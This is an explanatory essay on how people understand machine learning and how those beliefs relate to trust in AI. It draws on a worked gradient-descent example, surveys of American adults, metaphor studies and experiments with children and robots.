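# Why people think computers learn, and how that shapes their trust in AI

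## What it means to say that a computer learns

In machine learning, engineers build a computer program by adjusting its numbers to fit data, so that it gets better at a task, rather than by writing out every rule. Speech recognition, film recommendations and chatbots all depend on it. Most people who use these products have no reason to know how engineers built them, so they explain them using what they know about ordinary computers or other people. Researchers have studied these explanations in surveys, classrooms and experiments, many of them from before chatbots were widely used, and have repeatedly found two beliefs.

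The fixed-program belief is that a computer only does what programmers wrote and cannot improve from experience. Someone who holds it might see a photo app file a picture of a dog under "cats" and conclude that the app will keep doing so until somebody rewrites the code. The human-like-learning belief is that a machine learns as a person does, by understanding lessons and correcting itself. Someone who holds this belief might tell a chatbot that it has the wrong date for a battle, receive an apology, and assume that the next person who asks will get the right date. Both beliefs lead people to expect certain mistakes in the future, so they could affect how much people trust a machine and whether they want somebody to check its work.

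The idea that a computer can learn is about as old as computing, and so is the idea that it can't originate anything. Turing (1950) quoted Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything." Turing proposed writing a simple "child machine" and then educating it. He wrote of teachers, homework, punishments and rewards, but he meant the last two mechanically. A reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever came just before it, and this doesn't require the machine to have feelings.

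Turing also saw why the idea might look paradoxical. If a machine's rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, it seems they can't change. He answered that the basic rules of operation stay the same, while learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. His answer still works as a reply to the fixed-program belief. Programmers do write a procedure that never changes, but running it alters other things in the machine.

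### A definition and one step of training

The fixed-program belief fairly describes much software. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a web shop, where developers list the possible events and write a rule for each. The shop follows those rules, however many customers use it, until the developers update it. But nobody knows how to write a rule that lets a phone detect when someone says "Alexa." The phone's microphone collects roughly 44,000 samples a second, and the rule would have to turn those samples into a yes or a no. Engineers instead write a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect recordings labelled yes or no. A separate procedure, the learning algorithm, uses the recordings to set the numbers.

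A common definition of machine learning, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces for students, is the "ability to learn without being explicitly programmed." This doesn't help anyone who doubts that computers learn, because it uses the word "learn" without explaining it. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997) gave a definition that people can test, in which a program learns from experience E if its performance at a task T, according to a measure P, improves with E. In Mitchell's example, the task is playing checkers, a natural measure is the share of games won, and the experience is practice.

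Training is the phase in which a model's numbers change, and a model with one adjustable number is enough to show what happens. In the model y = w·x, x is the input, y is the output and w is the adjustable number, which starts at 1. The training data consist of one example, in which x = 2 and the correct output is y = 6.

The model multiplies w = 1 by x = 2 and predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, here 16. The learning algorithm then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. For this model it equals 2·x·(prediction − correct answer), so 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly lowers the error. The algorithm therefore moves w in the direction opposite to the gradient, by a fraction of the gradient's size that the engineer chose in advance. With a fraction of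 0.1, the new value of w is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, and the prediction rises from 2 to 5.2. Repeating the step brings the prediction closer to 6.

| Training steps completed | w | Prediction for x = 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | about 0.001 |

In Mitchell's terms, the task is to predict y from x, the measure is squared error, the experience is the example, and performance has improved. No programmer wrote 2.6, so the fixed-program belief is wrong about this program. The program also improved without understanding anything. Large models run the same kind of arithmetic on billions of numbers and enormous collections of examples.

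The improvement might also fail to carry over to new inputs. Suppose the true relation was y = x + 4, which also gives 6 for x = 2. At x = 3 the correct answer would be 7, but a model trained to w = 3 would predict 9. Engineers hold back some data for testing to catch this kind of error. Dive into Deep Learning compares a model that does well only on its training data to a student who has memorised the practice questions but does poorly in the real exam.

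If training stops after the first step, w stays at 2.6. The model is now fixed, meaning that its numbers no longer change while people use it. It returns 5.2 every time someone enters x = 2. Even if a user objects that the answer should be 6, w doesn't change. The objection can affect the model only if someone saves it and uses it in further training.

### Before release, during use and between versions

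Most of the AI models that people now talk to do not change as people use them. In *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, Riemer and Peter (2025) distinguish "training-time learning," which happens while developers build a system, from "run-time learning," which would happen as people use it. ChatGPT learns only during training, and the "P" in GPT stands for "pre-trained." When a user corrects it, the correction does not carry over to other users. Developers can store notes about a user outside the model and insert them into later conversations, but this does not change the model itself.

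Chatbots improve from one year to the next because developers train them further and release the result as a later version. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes deployed language models as going through successive revisions of this kind. So a person who says "it used to get this wrong and now it gets it right" may have noticed a real change but be mistaken in thinking that their own correction caused it.

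Continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting after it is deployed, already has some commercial uses. Riemer and Peter cite Netflix's recommendation system, which learns as it goes on one narrow task. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models that predict maintenance needs had to incorporate data from each new configuration as it entered production, but the machines produced far too much data for Bosch to store it all and retrain the models from scratch each time. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives tested.

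The difficulty in the Bosch case was forgetting, which the one-number model can illustrate. Suppose w has reached 3, which suits the old product, and a new product follows the rule y = 5·x. Training on the new data alone pushes w towards 5. Once w reaches 5, the model outputs 10 for the old example instead of 6. A large model has room for both rules, but training on new data can still change the numbers that the old task relied on. Hou and colleagues call forgetting the central obstacle of the field. They review a benchmark named TRACE, on which language models trained on a series of new tasks lost some general ability and got worse at following instructions and behaving safely.

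*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a less obvious reason to keep a released model fixed. It argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of numbers. If those numbers change, the records no longer describe the model in use. People who want an AI system to learn from its mistakes are therefore also wishing, perhaps without noticing, for a system that differs from the one the testers approved.

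All of this could change. Hou and colleagues describe research methods that update a model's numbers during use, and systems that collect memories and reusable skills outside the model. These outside stores make Mitchell's definition awkward to apply. If a system does its job better this month because it saved notes on how last month's attempts went, its performance has improved with experience, so the system has learned even though the model inside it hasn't changed.

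### The dispute over the word

Some writers would rather not use "learning" for any of this. Riemer and Peter argue that people learn from experience, changing how they act after they do something that fails or read something surprising. They say a language model instead encodes mathematical relationships between pieces of text during training and then stops. *In Defence of Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by the psychologist Constance de Saint Laurent, lists "it can learn" as one of four myths about AI, along with the ideas that it can create, that it is neutral and that it can solve ethical problems. The paper supports using machine learning in research but objects to romanticising it. One danger it lists is that the people who build and use these systems escape responsibility for them.

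*Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2018) takes a stricter view and concludes that these machines do not learn. It models real learning on how people learn formal subjects such as mathematics, where the learner needs a justification as well as a correct answer. The toy model illustrates the point. At w = 2.984, it gives almost the right answer for x = 2 but has no justification for it, and it would have given the same answer if the true rule had been y = x + 4.

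The objection that I find most awkward for Mitchell's side concerns a book.

Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!* (2018), an opinion piece from an advocacy site, returns to a parable in which the binding of a much-used book cracks at the pages readers consult most, so the next reader finds those pages faster. The piece treats as absurd the idea that the book has learned what readers need, and concludes that machines, like the book, learn only metaphorically. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected to the parable. Mitchell's definition applies to computer programs, which excludes the book, but the book otherwise seems to meet it: there is a task (finding a page), a measure (the seconds it takes) and improvement with use.

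One can accept that result and say that engineers need a broad definition, because they want to know whether a program got better and can find out by measuring its performance. A definition strict enough to exclude every program would probably also exclude the conditioning of animals, which psychologists ordinarily count as learning. Supporters of the broad and strict definitions mostly agree about what happens inside the machine, but they disagree about how much the word "learning" implies a similarity to human learning. For a user, it is more useful to ask when the numbers inside the machine change and what data change them.

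### Folk theories and theories of machine

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of how a system works, whether or not it is correct. Experts have folk theories too. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who offers it. Many folk theories start from something true, such as the fact that current language models do not learn anything lasting during use. Lin warns that people isolate a fact like this and inflate it into a general account of what these systems are or could ever become.

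Even today's models can gain new abilities while their numbers stay fixed. Lin cites GeneGPT, in which researchers connected an existing language model to genetics databases without changing the model's numbers. The connected system scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Lin finds the opposite mistake in anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits, such as understanding or intention, to something that is not human. People correctly see that models write fluently and perform many tasks well, but go too far when they conclude that the models must have minds with beliefs and goals. Lin holds that current models show substantial "functional understanding," the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, without human-like experience. On this view, people are wrong to believe that computers learn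 as humans do, but the difference in process does not imply that the results must be poor.

Psychologists use the term "theory of machine" for the wider set of lay beliefs about how machines reach decisions, by analogy with the "theory of mind" that people apply to one another. Around 2006, Levin, Saylor and colleagues, in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, asked 33 adults to predict the behaviour of a person, a computer or a robot in six situations. In one situation, the person or machine has reached for one of two objects, the objects then swap places, and participants predict whether the next reach will follow the object or go to the old location. Following the object counts as the intentional answer because it implies a goal. Participants gave intentional answers 59 percent of the time for the person, 38 percent for the computer and 45 percent for the robot. The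 robot's figure was not reliably different from either of the others.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 23 students, had a similar result. The researchers told students that a person's brain had an unfamiliar mental process. Students judged that a computer had it too 64 percent of the time when the process concerned something like memory capacity, and 39 percent when it concerned other people's beliefs, desires or goals. Both samples were small. In the prediction experiment, the researchers also used more mechanical wording for the computer than for the person, which may explain some of the gap. Neither experiment tested beliefs about learning, and a person can think that a computer has no goals but still improves with practice.

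*Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments with 2,664 Americans. Participants predicted how a human judge and a computer judge would decide a case, such as whether a bus company was to blame for killing a woman's dog. The evidence was either a witness or the share of local buses that the company ran. In one experiment, participants rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 out of 7 for the computer and 4.61 for the human. The researchers had expected people to think a computer would treat both kinds of evidence alike. The first four experiments did not support this, but the last two did. In the sixth, however, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the story with cartoon pictures, so these beliefs are probably not very firm.

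English and colleagues mention that people may hold the fixed-program belief, but they did not measure it. Asking about "computers" in general is also a problem, because someone may well believe, correctly, that a pocket calculator never learns and that Netflix does, but also believe, mistakenly, that a chatbot learns the way a child does. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, proposes that research on theory of machine should look at how people distinguish one algorithm from another, as well as algorithms from humans.

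### Trust, reliance and calibration

The word "trust" is disputed, much like "learning." Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that some philosophers think trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, because real trust depends on the other party's good will, so people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. The psychologists respond that people talk and act as if they trust AI anyway. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon."

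The most important distinction when interpreting experiments on trust in AI is between what people say and what they do. Trust here means a person's stated confidence in a system, which a questionnaire can measure. Reliance means how far the person acts on the system's advice, which researchers can observe by checking whether people change an answer after seeing the machine's. The two do not always match. Everett and colleagues review studies in which people said they trusted a system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. A survey showing that people distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they ignore its advice.

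People's trust in AI also depends on which system they are asked about. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. If a tool identifies common moles correctly nine times in ten and rare ones six times in ten, a doctor with calibrated trust would rely on it for the common moles and double-check the rare ones. People trust too little when they prefer a human's judgement even though an algorithm does better, which is called algorithm aversion, and too much when they follow a poor tool without checking it.

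Beliefs about learning affect trust because a tool's reliability can change. Suppose the tool misreads a rare mole on Monday and the doctor enters a correction. If the correction doesn't change the model, the tool is no more reliable on Tuesday, and a doctor who thinks it has learned from the mistake will trust it too much. Now suppose the developer releases a retrained version in June that classifies rare moles correctly nine times in ten. A doctor who is convinced that programs never improve may keep spending time double-checking every rare mole because of an error the old model made.

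## How American adults think chatbots learned to write

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They weighted the answers to match the adult population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The institute's write-up focused on attitudes to AI, but it also released the full dataset, which includes a short quiz about chatbots. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, analyses the quiz answers.

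Most people knew what a chatbot does, even though 42 percent had never used one. When the pollsters offered four descriptions, 86 percent chose writing and answering questions with text. The rest thought chatbots mainly play video games, control robots or manage spreadsheets.

People did much worse on the question of how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the answer scored as correct, that AI "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles." Another 33 percent chose "programmers wrote down rules for how to write," and 23 percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The post doesn't account for the remaining 5 percent.

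The pollsters also asked what the AI does when it responds to a question. Only 28 percent said it was guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it had learned. The most common answer, at 45 percent, was "looking up the exact answer in a database." Another 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each reply. So two thirds of American adults chose an answer that implies the chatbot's reply exists before anyone asks the question.

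A simple random sample of 2,301 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The pollsters' margin is wider, equivalent to that of a simple random sample of about 940, probably because weighting made some respondents count for much more than others. That is still enough to show that more people think chatbots look up answers in a database than think they predict words. The 6-point lead of "read huge amounts of text" over "programmers wrote down rules" is less certain, because with an effective sample of 940, two equally popular answers could easily end up 5 points apart by chance.

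College graduates and frequent users of AI were more likely to say that AI had read a lot of text. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules, and Gen Z, the youngest adults in the sample, answered correctly most often. The post does not give the size of these differences.

Using chatbots did not seem to help people understand what happens when they ask one a question. Among regular users, 27 percent chose word prediction and 44 percent chose database lookup, almost the same as in the whole sample. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside a language model, offers a likely reason. A chat window shows the reply as finished text and hides the process behind it, in which the program runs again for every word or piece of a word. Someone could use a chatbot every day and see little that conflicts with the database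 theory, except that the same question sometimes gets different answers.

The database theory may also be an older belief about the internet that people now apply to chatbots. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites 2008 research in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of its underlying infrastructure.

### Problems with the quiz

The answer that the pollsters scored as correct describes training with a human word, "read". A person who reads a book understands the sentences and can usually say afterwards what the book was about. Training, by contrast, makes a language model better at predicting the next piece of text. Someone who chooses "read" may have that process in mind, but may equally imagine a machine that understood the books, or one that kept copies of them all.

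Many of these people did not have an accurate picture. Since 39 percent of the sample chose "read" and only 28 percent chose word prediction, at least 11 percent must have chosen "read" and then given a wrong answer about what happens when someone asks a question. That is more than a quarter of everyone who got the learning question right. The true share could be far higher, and anyone with the public dataset could calculate it.

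The pollsters might have avoided the human verb "learn." *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a similar item on how language models generate text, with the correct answer "by repeatedly predicting the next most likely word." The wrong options are copying text, using search engines and following a complex set of strict rules. This wording is better, but the researchers gave the item only to participants who had just seen an explanation of the mechanism. Their quiz also has a true-or-false item about whether language models need a lot of data "in order to learn."

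In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra and Henriksen (2026) accept such words as shorthand but worry that people end up taking them literally. They cite the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1976 called such words "wishful mnemonics," names that researchers choose in the hope that their programs will one day do what the names describe.

People may also use human verbs for a model without picturing it as human-like. Lincroft and colleagues let non-experts watch a model's predictions form layer by layer, with a probability beside each candidate word. One participant afterwards praised the breakdown of "how the AI thinks about each following word with a percentage." This person used "thinks" in a fairly good description of the mechanism.

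Some of the answers scored as wrong are partly right. Developers do train chatbots on example answers that people have written, so the 23 percent who chose typed-in answers were describing a real part of the process, though not the main one. The database answer is also partly right. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, has a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database." The card explains that the model stores neither its training texts nor the knowledge in them as such, and cannot look anything up. It adds that lookup strategies now exist outside the model, such as searching the web, but that what the model writes may not match what the search finds.

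Many people use chatbots as if they were search engines. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which searching for information was the most common reason employed adults gave for using a chatbot, at 42 percent. A respondent who had just watched a chatbot search the web and list its sources had some reason to choose "looking up," although "exact answer in a database" would still be wrong.

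A forced choice also limits what people can tell pollsters. The four answers about what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question add up to 100 percent, so nobody answered "I don't know." Some respondents presumably clicked at random. Their clicks would have been split about evenly among the four answers, and only 6 percent of the sample chose the least popular one, the human writer. So at most about 24 percent of respondents clicked at random, and they could account for up to 6 of the 28 points for word prediction.

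The options also had a more serious gap: none was for the view that the AI thinks about the question and works out a reply, which people who believe AI learns like a human would probably want to choose. The learning question did have an option for the fixed-program belief, and a third of the sample chose it. But the pollsters asked how AI systems learn to write, which presupposes that they learn, and a person may think that programmers wrote the rules without thinking that the program can never improve. The quiz therefore can't show which of the two beliefs is more common.

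### Descriptions in people's own words

One way around these problems is to let people describe AI however they like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from nationally representative samples of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a language model to group responses with similar meanings, then sorted the groups by hand until they had 20 main metaphors. These are the ones that bear most on how people think AI works or learns:

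| Metaphor | Share of responses | Typical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | Something that reasons and thinks |
| Search engine | 9% | Something that sifts through data on the internet |
| Computer | 7% | Software with greater processing power |
| Library | 5% | A store of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia |
| Mirror | 4% | Something that reflects or imitates people |
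| Child | 4% | Something that learns and grows |
| Animal | 2% | Often a dog that someone trains |

Some participants gave the same explanations the pollsters later offered as options. One described a computer in which every piece of data is tied to key words, so that when someone uses the word, "a bunch of data with that tag is pulled up." Another wrote, "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding." But retrieval explanations were much rarer than in the quiz. Search engines and libraries together made up about 14 percent of the metaphors, compared with 45 percent for database lookup in the quiz.

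Much of that difference probably comes from the task. People asked for a metaphor can describe what AI is like to deal with, or what they fear from it, without saying how it works. About 4 percent compared AI to a genie or another mysterious being, and presumably few of them meant to explain how it works. The metaphors therefore show that most people don't volunteer the database theory, but they are weak evidence about how many would endorse it if somebody suggested it.

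Few people brought up learning unprompted either. Eight percent compared AI to a child, an animal or a growing thing such as a plant, with growing things accounting for 2 percent, and some of these responses had nothing to do with learning. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf because it is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous." Some of those who did mention learning came close to the human-like-learning belief. One wrote that a child "absorbs and learns from those around it," which would be misleading as a description of a chatbot with a fixed model. Participants who compared AI to a dog being trained were closer to the truth. One described showing the dog what to do and rewarding it for doing well, which resembles the mechanical rewards that Turing proposed for his child machine.

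No group clearly matches the fixed-program belief. The belief might be included in the tool and computer groups, or people might rarely express it unless a pollster suggests it.

The way researchers sort responses also affects how many beliefs they find. In a smaller project, published in 2024, researchers asked 99 people to suggest metaphors for AI, then used responses from 267 others in a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together. They found three folk beliefs about AI (the unknown, the assistants and the machines), where Cheng and colleagues had 20 metaphors. They also found three about robots (assistants, companions and tools), and none of the six beliefs is about learning.

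Over the period that Cheng and colleagues studied, the share of metaphors for AI that their software classed as human-like rose by 34 percent. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends, assistants and children, and less often to computers and search engines. Cheng and colleagues and the pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't show that the database theory was dying out by 2024 and then recovered by August 2025.

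Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence on a scale from −1 to 1. Their software represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. To score warmth, they averaged the lists for words that people associate with warmth, subtracted the average for words associated with coldness, and measured how closely each metaphor's list aligned with the result. They scored competence the same way. Over the period, average warmth rose by 41 percent and average competence fell by 8 percent.

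Scores for single responses can be strange. The software scored the remark about a computer predicting the next word with no understanding as warm, and "AI is like having a forever friend because they cant get up and leave" as cold, though the second score may be fair. Averages over thousands of responses should be more reliable, but the software scored the wording, so a person who correctly explains that a chatbot predicts words may appear to have a low opinion of it.

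### What each answer implies about errors

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1934. What they should expect next depends on how they think the chatbot works.

| Belief about the chatbot | What the mistake is | When it will happen again | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks up answers in a database | A wrong entry | Whenever anyone asks about this bridge | Correcting the entry |
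| It follows programmers' rules | A bug | Whenever the faulty rule applies, perhaps for other bridges too | Rewriting the rule |
| It recites a prewritten script | A scriptwriter's mistake | Whenever the script reaches that line | Rewriting the line |
| A person writes each reply | A slip or a gap in someone's knowledge | Perhaps never, if another writer knows the date | Telling the writer |
| It predicts the next words | A wrong prediction | Possibly in some conversations and not in others | Further training or a reliable source, either of which lowers the risk |

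The first three beliefs encourage people to judge that an error has a lasting cause and will happen again, which psychologists call a stability attribution. They also imply that somebody could find the cause and remove it permanently.

Word prediction is different because it can produce a wrong answer even when nobody entered false information and the code works as intended. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program often picks among the likely ones at random. If, to use invented numbers, the model gives the correct year, 1934, a probability of 70 percent and wrong years a total of 30 percent, about three in ten users will get a wrong year. Someone who asks three times in separate conversations has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of seeing at least one wrong year.

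If the program always picked the most likely word, it would give the right year for this bridge every time, but it would also be wrong every time about any bridge for which the model gives a wrong year the highest probability. A prediction error can therefore recur in every reply or appear only in some, and the user usually can't tell which from one reply.

The database theory causes more trouble when the chatbot is right. A person who checks a bridge's date once and finds it correct could reasonably assume that the chatbot will give everyone the same date, and will give it again next week. They would also expect no answer if the database had a gap, but a language model with little information about a bridge may still write a plausible year.

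Many people know about this last problem without knowing the mechanism. In the Searchlight quiz, 51 percent correctly said that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up. Since only 28 percent chose word prediction, at least 23 percent of the sample knew what hallucination was but had some other theory of what a chatbot does. The other half may still have known that chatbots invent things. About 21 percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Both are reasonable guesses for someone who has never met the term. People who don't use AI did slightly better than users, by 52 percent to 49. The post calls this surprising, but a gap of 3 points between groups of this size could easily be chance.

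People's reactions to a strange answer may also depend on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in which users with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical reply as a machine error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. The Searchlight quiz had no option that matched the novices' view.

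### Whether these beliefs affect trust

*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it more than they should. This is plausible, but the survey did not test whether any of these beliefs causes trust. Trust also depends on what people think the chatbot looks up. Someone who thinks it retrieves whatever strangers have posted online could still trust it very little.

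Cheng and colleagues asked people how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, race, the date of the response and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in their answers. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6 percent. When the researchers considered the metaphors without those scores, people who compared AI to a library, a friend, a teacher or an assistant tended to trust it more. Higher trust was therefore associated with a metaphor of stored knowledge as well as with some human ones. People who compared AI to a thief, which is also a human metaphor, trusted it less.

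None of this shows that the metaphors caused the trust. People who already like AI may choose friendlier metaphors, and participants gave their metaphor just before the questions about trust, so choosing it could have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues make no causal claim. They also measured how much participants trusted AI, not how much they relied on a chatbot's answers.

The two surveys don't show whether believing that chatbots follow a fixed program makes AI seem dependable. Older people in the Searchlight sample more often chose the programmers' rules, and older people in the metaphor study trusted AI more. But different people answered different questions in the two surveys, a year or more apart, so nobody knows whether the older people who chose the rules were also the ones who trusted AI.

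A more direct test is to change what people believe and then observe what they do with a chatbot's advice. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), who gave participants a short explanation of how a language model works and where it fails. Participants accepted incorrect recommendations as often as before and ignored correct ones more often. The explanation should have helped if false beliefs about how the model works were the main reason people rely on bad answers, but it may have been too short to change what participants believed. Participants in a two-hour workshop that Clerc and colleagues ran in 2026 did get better at judging whether a chatbot's responses were accurate.

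## Children and school students who are taught how machines learn

In spring 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab asked preschool children whether robots can learn. The 80 children, aged four to six and at four schools in the Boston area, trained a small robot built from a smartphone and LEGO bricks. *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) describes what they believed before and after.

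A researcher read children the opinions of two cartoon monsters, one who thought robots can't learn new things and one who thought they can. Each child sided with one of the monsters or chose the middle. Before the activities, 66 percent sided with the monster who thought robots can learn, and afterwards 75 percent did. If all 80 children answered both times, this is a net change of about seven children. The researchers found statistically reliable changes in two other opinions but not in this one, and they had no comparison group that played with the robot without training it. Williams (2018), in *PopBots*, a master's thesis on the same project, concludes that the children came to understand robots as "learning" machines, but most of them already thought robots could learn before the activities.

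Williams and colleagues don't break this answer down by age, but some of the other answers differed greatly between age groups. After the activities, 80 percent of the pre-kindergarten children (aged four or five) said that robots were more like toys than people, but only 15 percent of the kindergarten children (aged five or six) did. More than half of the younger group also thought robots were smarter than them, compared with 16 percent of the older group.

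Before the activities, only 3 percent of the children sided with a monster who thought that robots don't follow rules. So nearly all the children who believed that robots can learn either believed that robots also follow rules or weren't sure whether they do. The two beliefs are compatible. Turing described his child machine in roughly this way, with basic rules that stay the same while it learns.

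After the activities, fewer children said that robots always follow rules, and this was one of the reliable changes. Williams and colleagues think the cause was an activity in which the robot remixed a tune, which they included to show that robots can be creative. But the remixing program also followed rules. It sped up a tune by splitting long notes into several short ones (Williams, Park and colleagues, 2019, *PopBots*). The activity may therefore have led some children to give up a correct belief.

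In the slides for their paper, Williams and colleagues credit the monster questionnaire to *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017). In that earlier study, 26 children aged three to ten played with two smart speakers, a toy robot and a chatbot, then put a sticker near the monster they agreed with. Druga and colleagues report no results for a question about learning, but they mention that the children believed they could teach the devices. Some children also treated identical Amazon speakers as separate individuals. When one speaker couldn't answer a question, a child suggested asking "the other Alexa," although both speakers send the question to the same online service.

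### Why the robot put chocolate with the healthy foods

In one activity in the Boston classrooms, children taught a robot which foods were healthy. The robot's program started with a database listing the colour, food group, calories and sugar of 20 foods, but not whether they were healthy. The child supplied that information by dragging pictures of food into a good group or a bad group, and could then tap any other food to hear the robot's guess.

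The program used a method called nearest neighbours. When the child had labelled three foods or fewer, the program found the labelled food most similar to the new one and copied its label.

Suppose a child puts strawberries and tomatoes in the good group, labels nothing else, and taps chocolate. The program finds the labelled food most similar to chocolate and copies its label. Neither food is much like chocolate, but both are labelled "good," so chocolate goes in the good group. So would every other food in the database, because the program has no example of a bad food. If the child then puts ice cream in the bad group, chocolate will probably join it, because the two are more alike in sugar and calories. The child changes only the data, not the code.

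Many of the children seemed to follow this. In one test question, someone puts ice cream in the good group and bananas in the bad group, and the child has to say where the robot will put corn. The answer is the bad group, because corn is more like bananas. Williams and colleagues report that 85.5 percent of the children got this right, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Some may have noticed that the labels were the wrong way round and reversed the label for corn too, without comparing any foods.

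Younger children had more trouble with similarity itself. Children were asked whether a banana, a strawberry or milk was most like a tomato. According to the slides, 98 percent of the kindergarten children chose the strawberry, but only 39 percent of the pre-kindergarten children did, not much better than guessing.

The food program uses nearest neighbours, so it keeps its labelled examples and compares each new food with them. The one-number model, by contrast, can discard each example after using it to change w. The food program still meets Mitchell's definition if it sorts foods better with more examples, but a child who generalised from it might conclude that every learning machine stores its training data and searches through them.

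The children also played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that learned from them, using each child's previous moves to predict the next one. The researchers programmed the robot to say, "The more you play me, the better we will get." This was a fair description of the game, but it would mislead a child who applied it to a chatbot whose model doesn't change with use.

### When a helpful partner starts making mistakes

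A child's opinion about what robots can do doesn't tell us how the child will react when a robot gets something wrong. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested such reactions with an online word game played by 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults.

Each player saw eight unfamiliar objects, one at a time, with three made-up names for each. A partner suggested a name, and the player then chose one. The partner, shown in recorded videos, was a young woman for half the players and a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall for the other half. The partner was right about the first four objects and wrong about the last four.

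The partner reacted to each error in one of three ways, depending on the version of the game. The "mistaken" partner said, "oops I made a mistake." The "apologetic" partner said this too and added, "I am so sorry." The "uncooperative" partner pointed and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." With two partners and three reactions, there were six versions, each with 28 children and 28 adults.

Flanagan and colleagues counted how often players chose the suggested name. This count measures reliance, because it records what players did, though the researchers call it trust. The ranges below cover the different versions of the game.

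| Object | Partner's record so far | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| Sixth | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Seventh | 4 right, 2 wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Eighth | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

A player who ignored the partner and picked at random would choose the suggested name a third of the time. One error reduced the partner's influence only slightly, but after two errors many players stopped following the suggestions.

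Older children followed the partner less than younger ones did, even while the partner was getting everything right. Six- and seven-year-olds also reacted more strongly to errors than adults did. Their rate of following fell by 45 percentage points between the first five objects and the last three, compared with 33 for adults. The fall among four- and five-year-olds wasn't reliably different from either group's. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously because teachers now assess them on what they know.

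A partner's apparent intention affected whether children followed it. By the seventh object, they were less likely to follow the uncooperative partner than one who admitted a mistake, and only 7 percent followed the uncooperative woman. Adults followed the uncooperative partner about as often as the other partners, even though they saw it as malicious.

The adults did not necessarily trust the partner too much. Before the last object, the partner had been right four times out of seven, while a guess among three names would be right only one time in three. Adults who went by the whole record therefore had a reason to follow the partner, though any who noticed that all the errors were recent, and judged that whatever caused them would continue, had a reason to stop.

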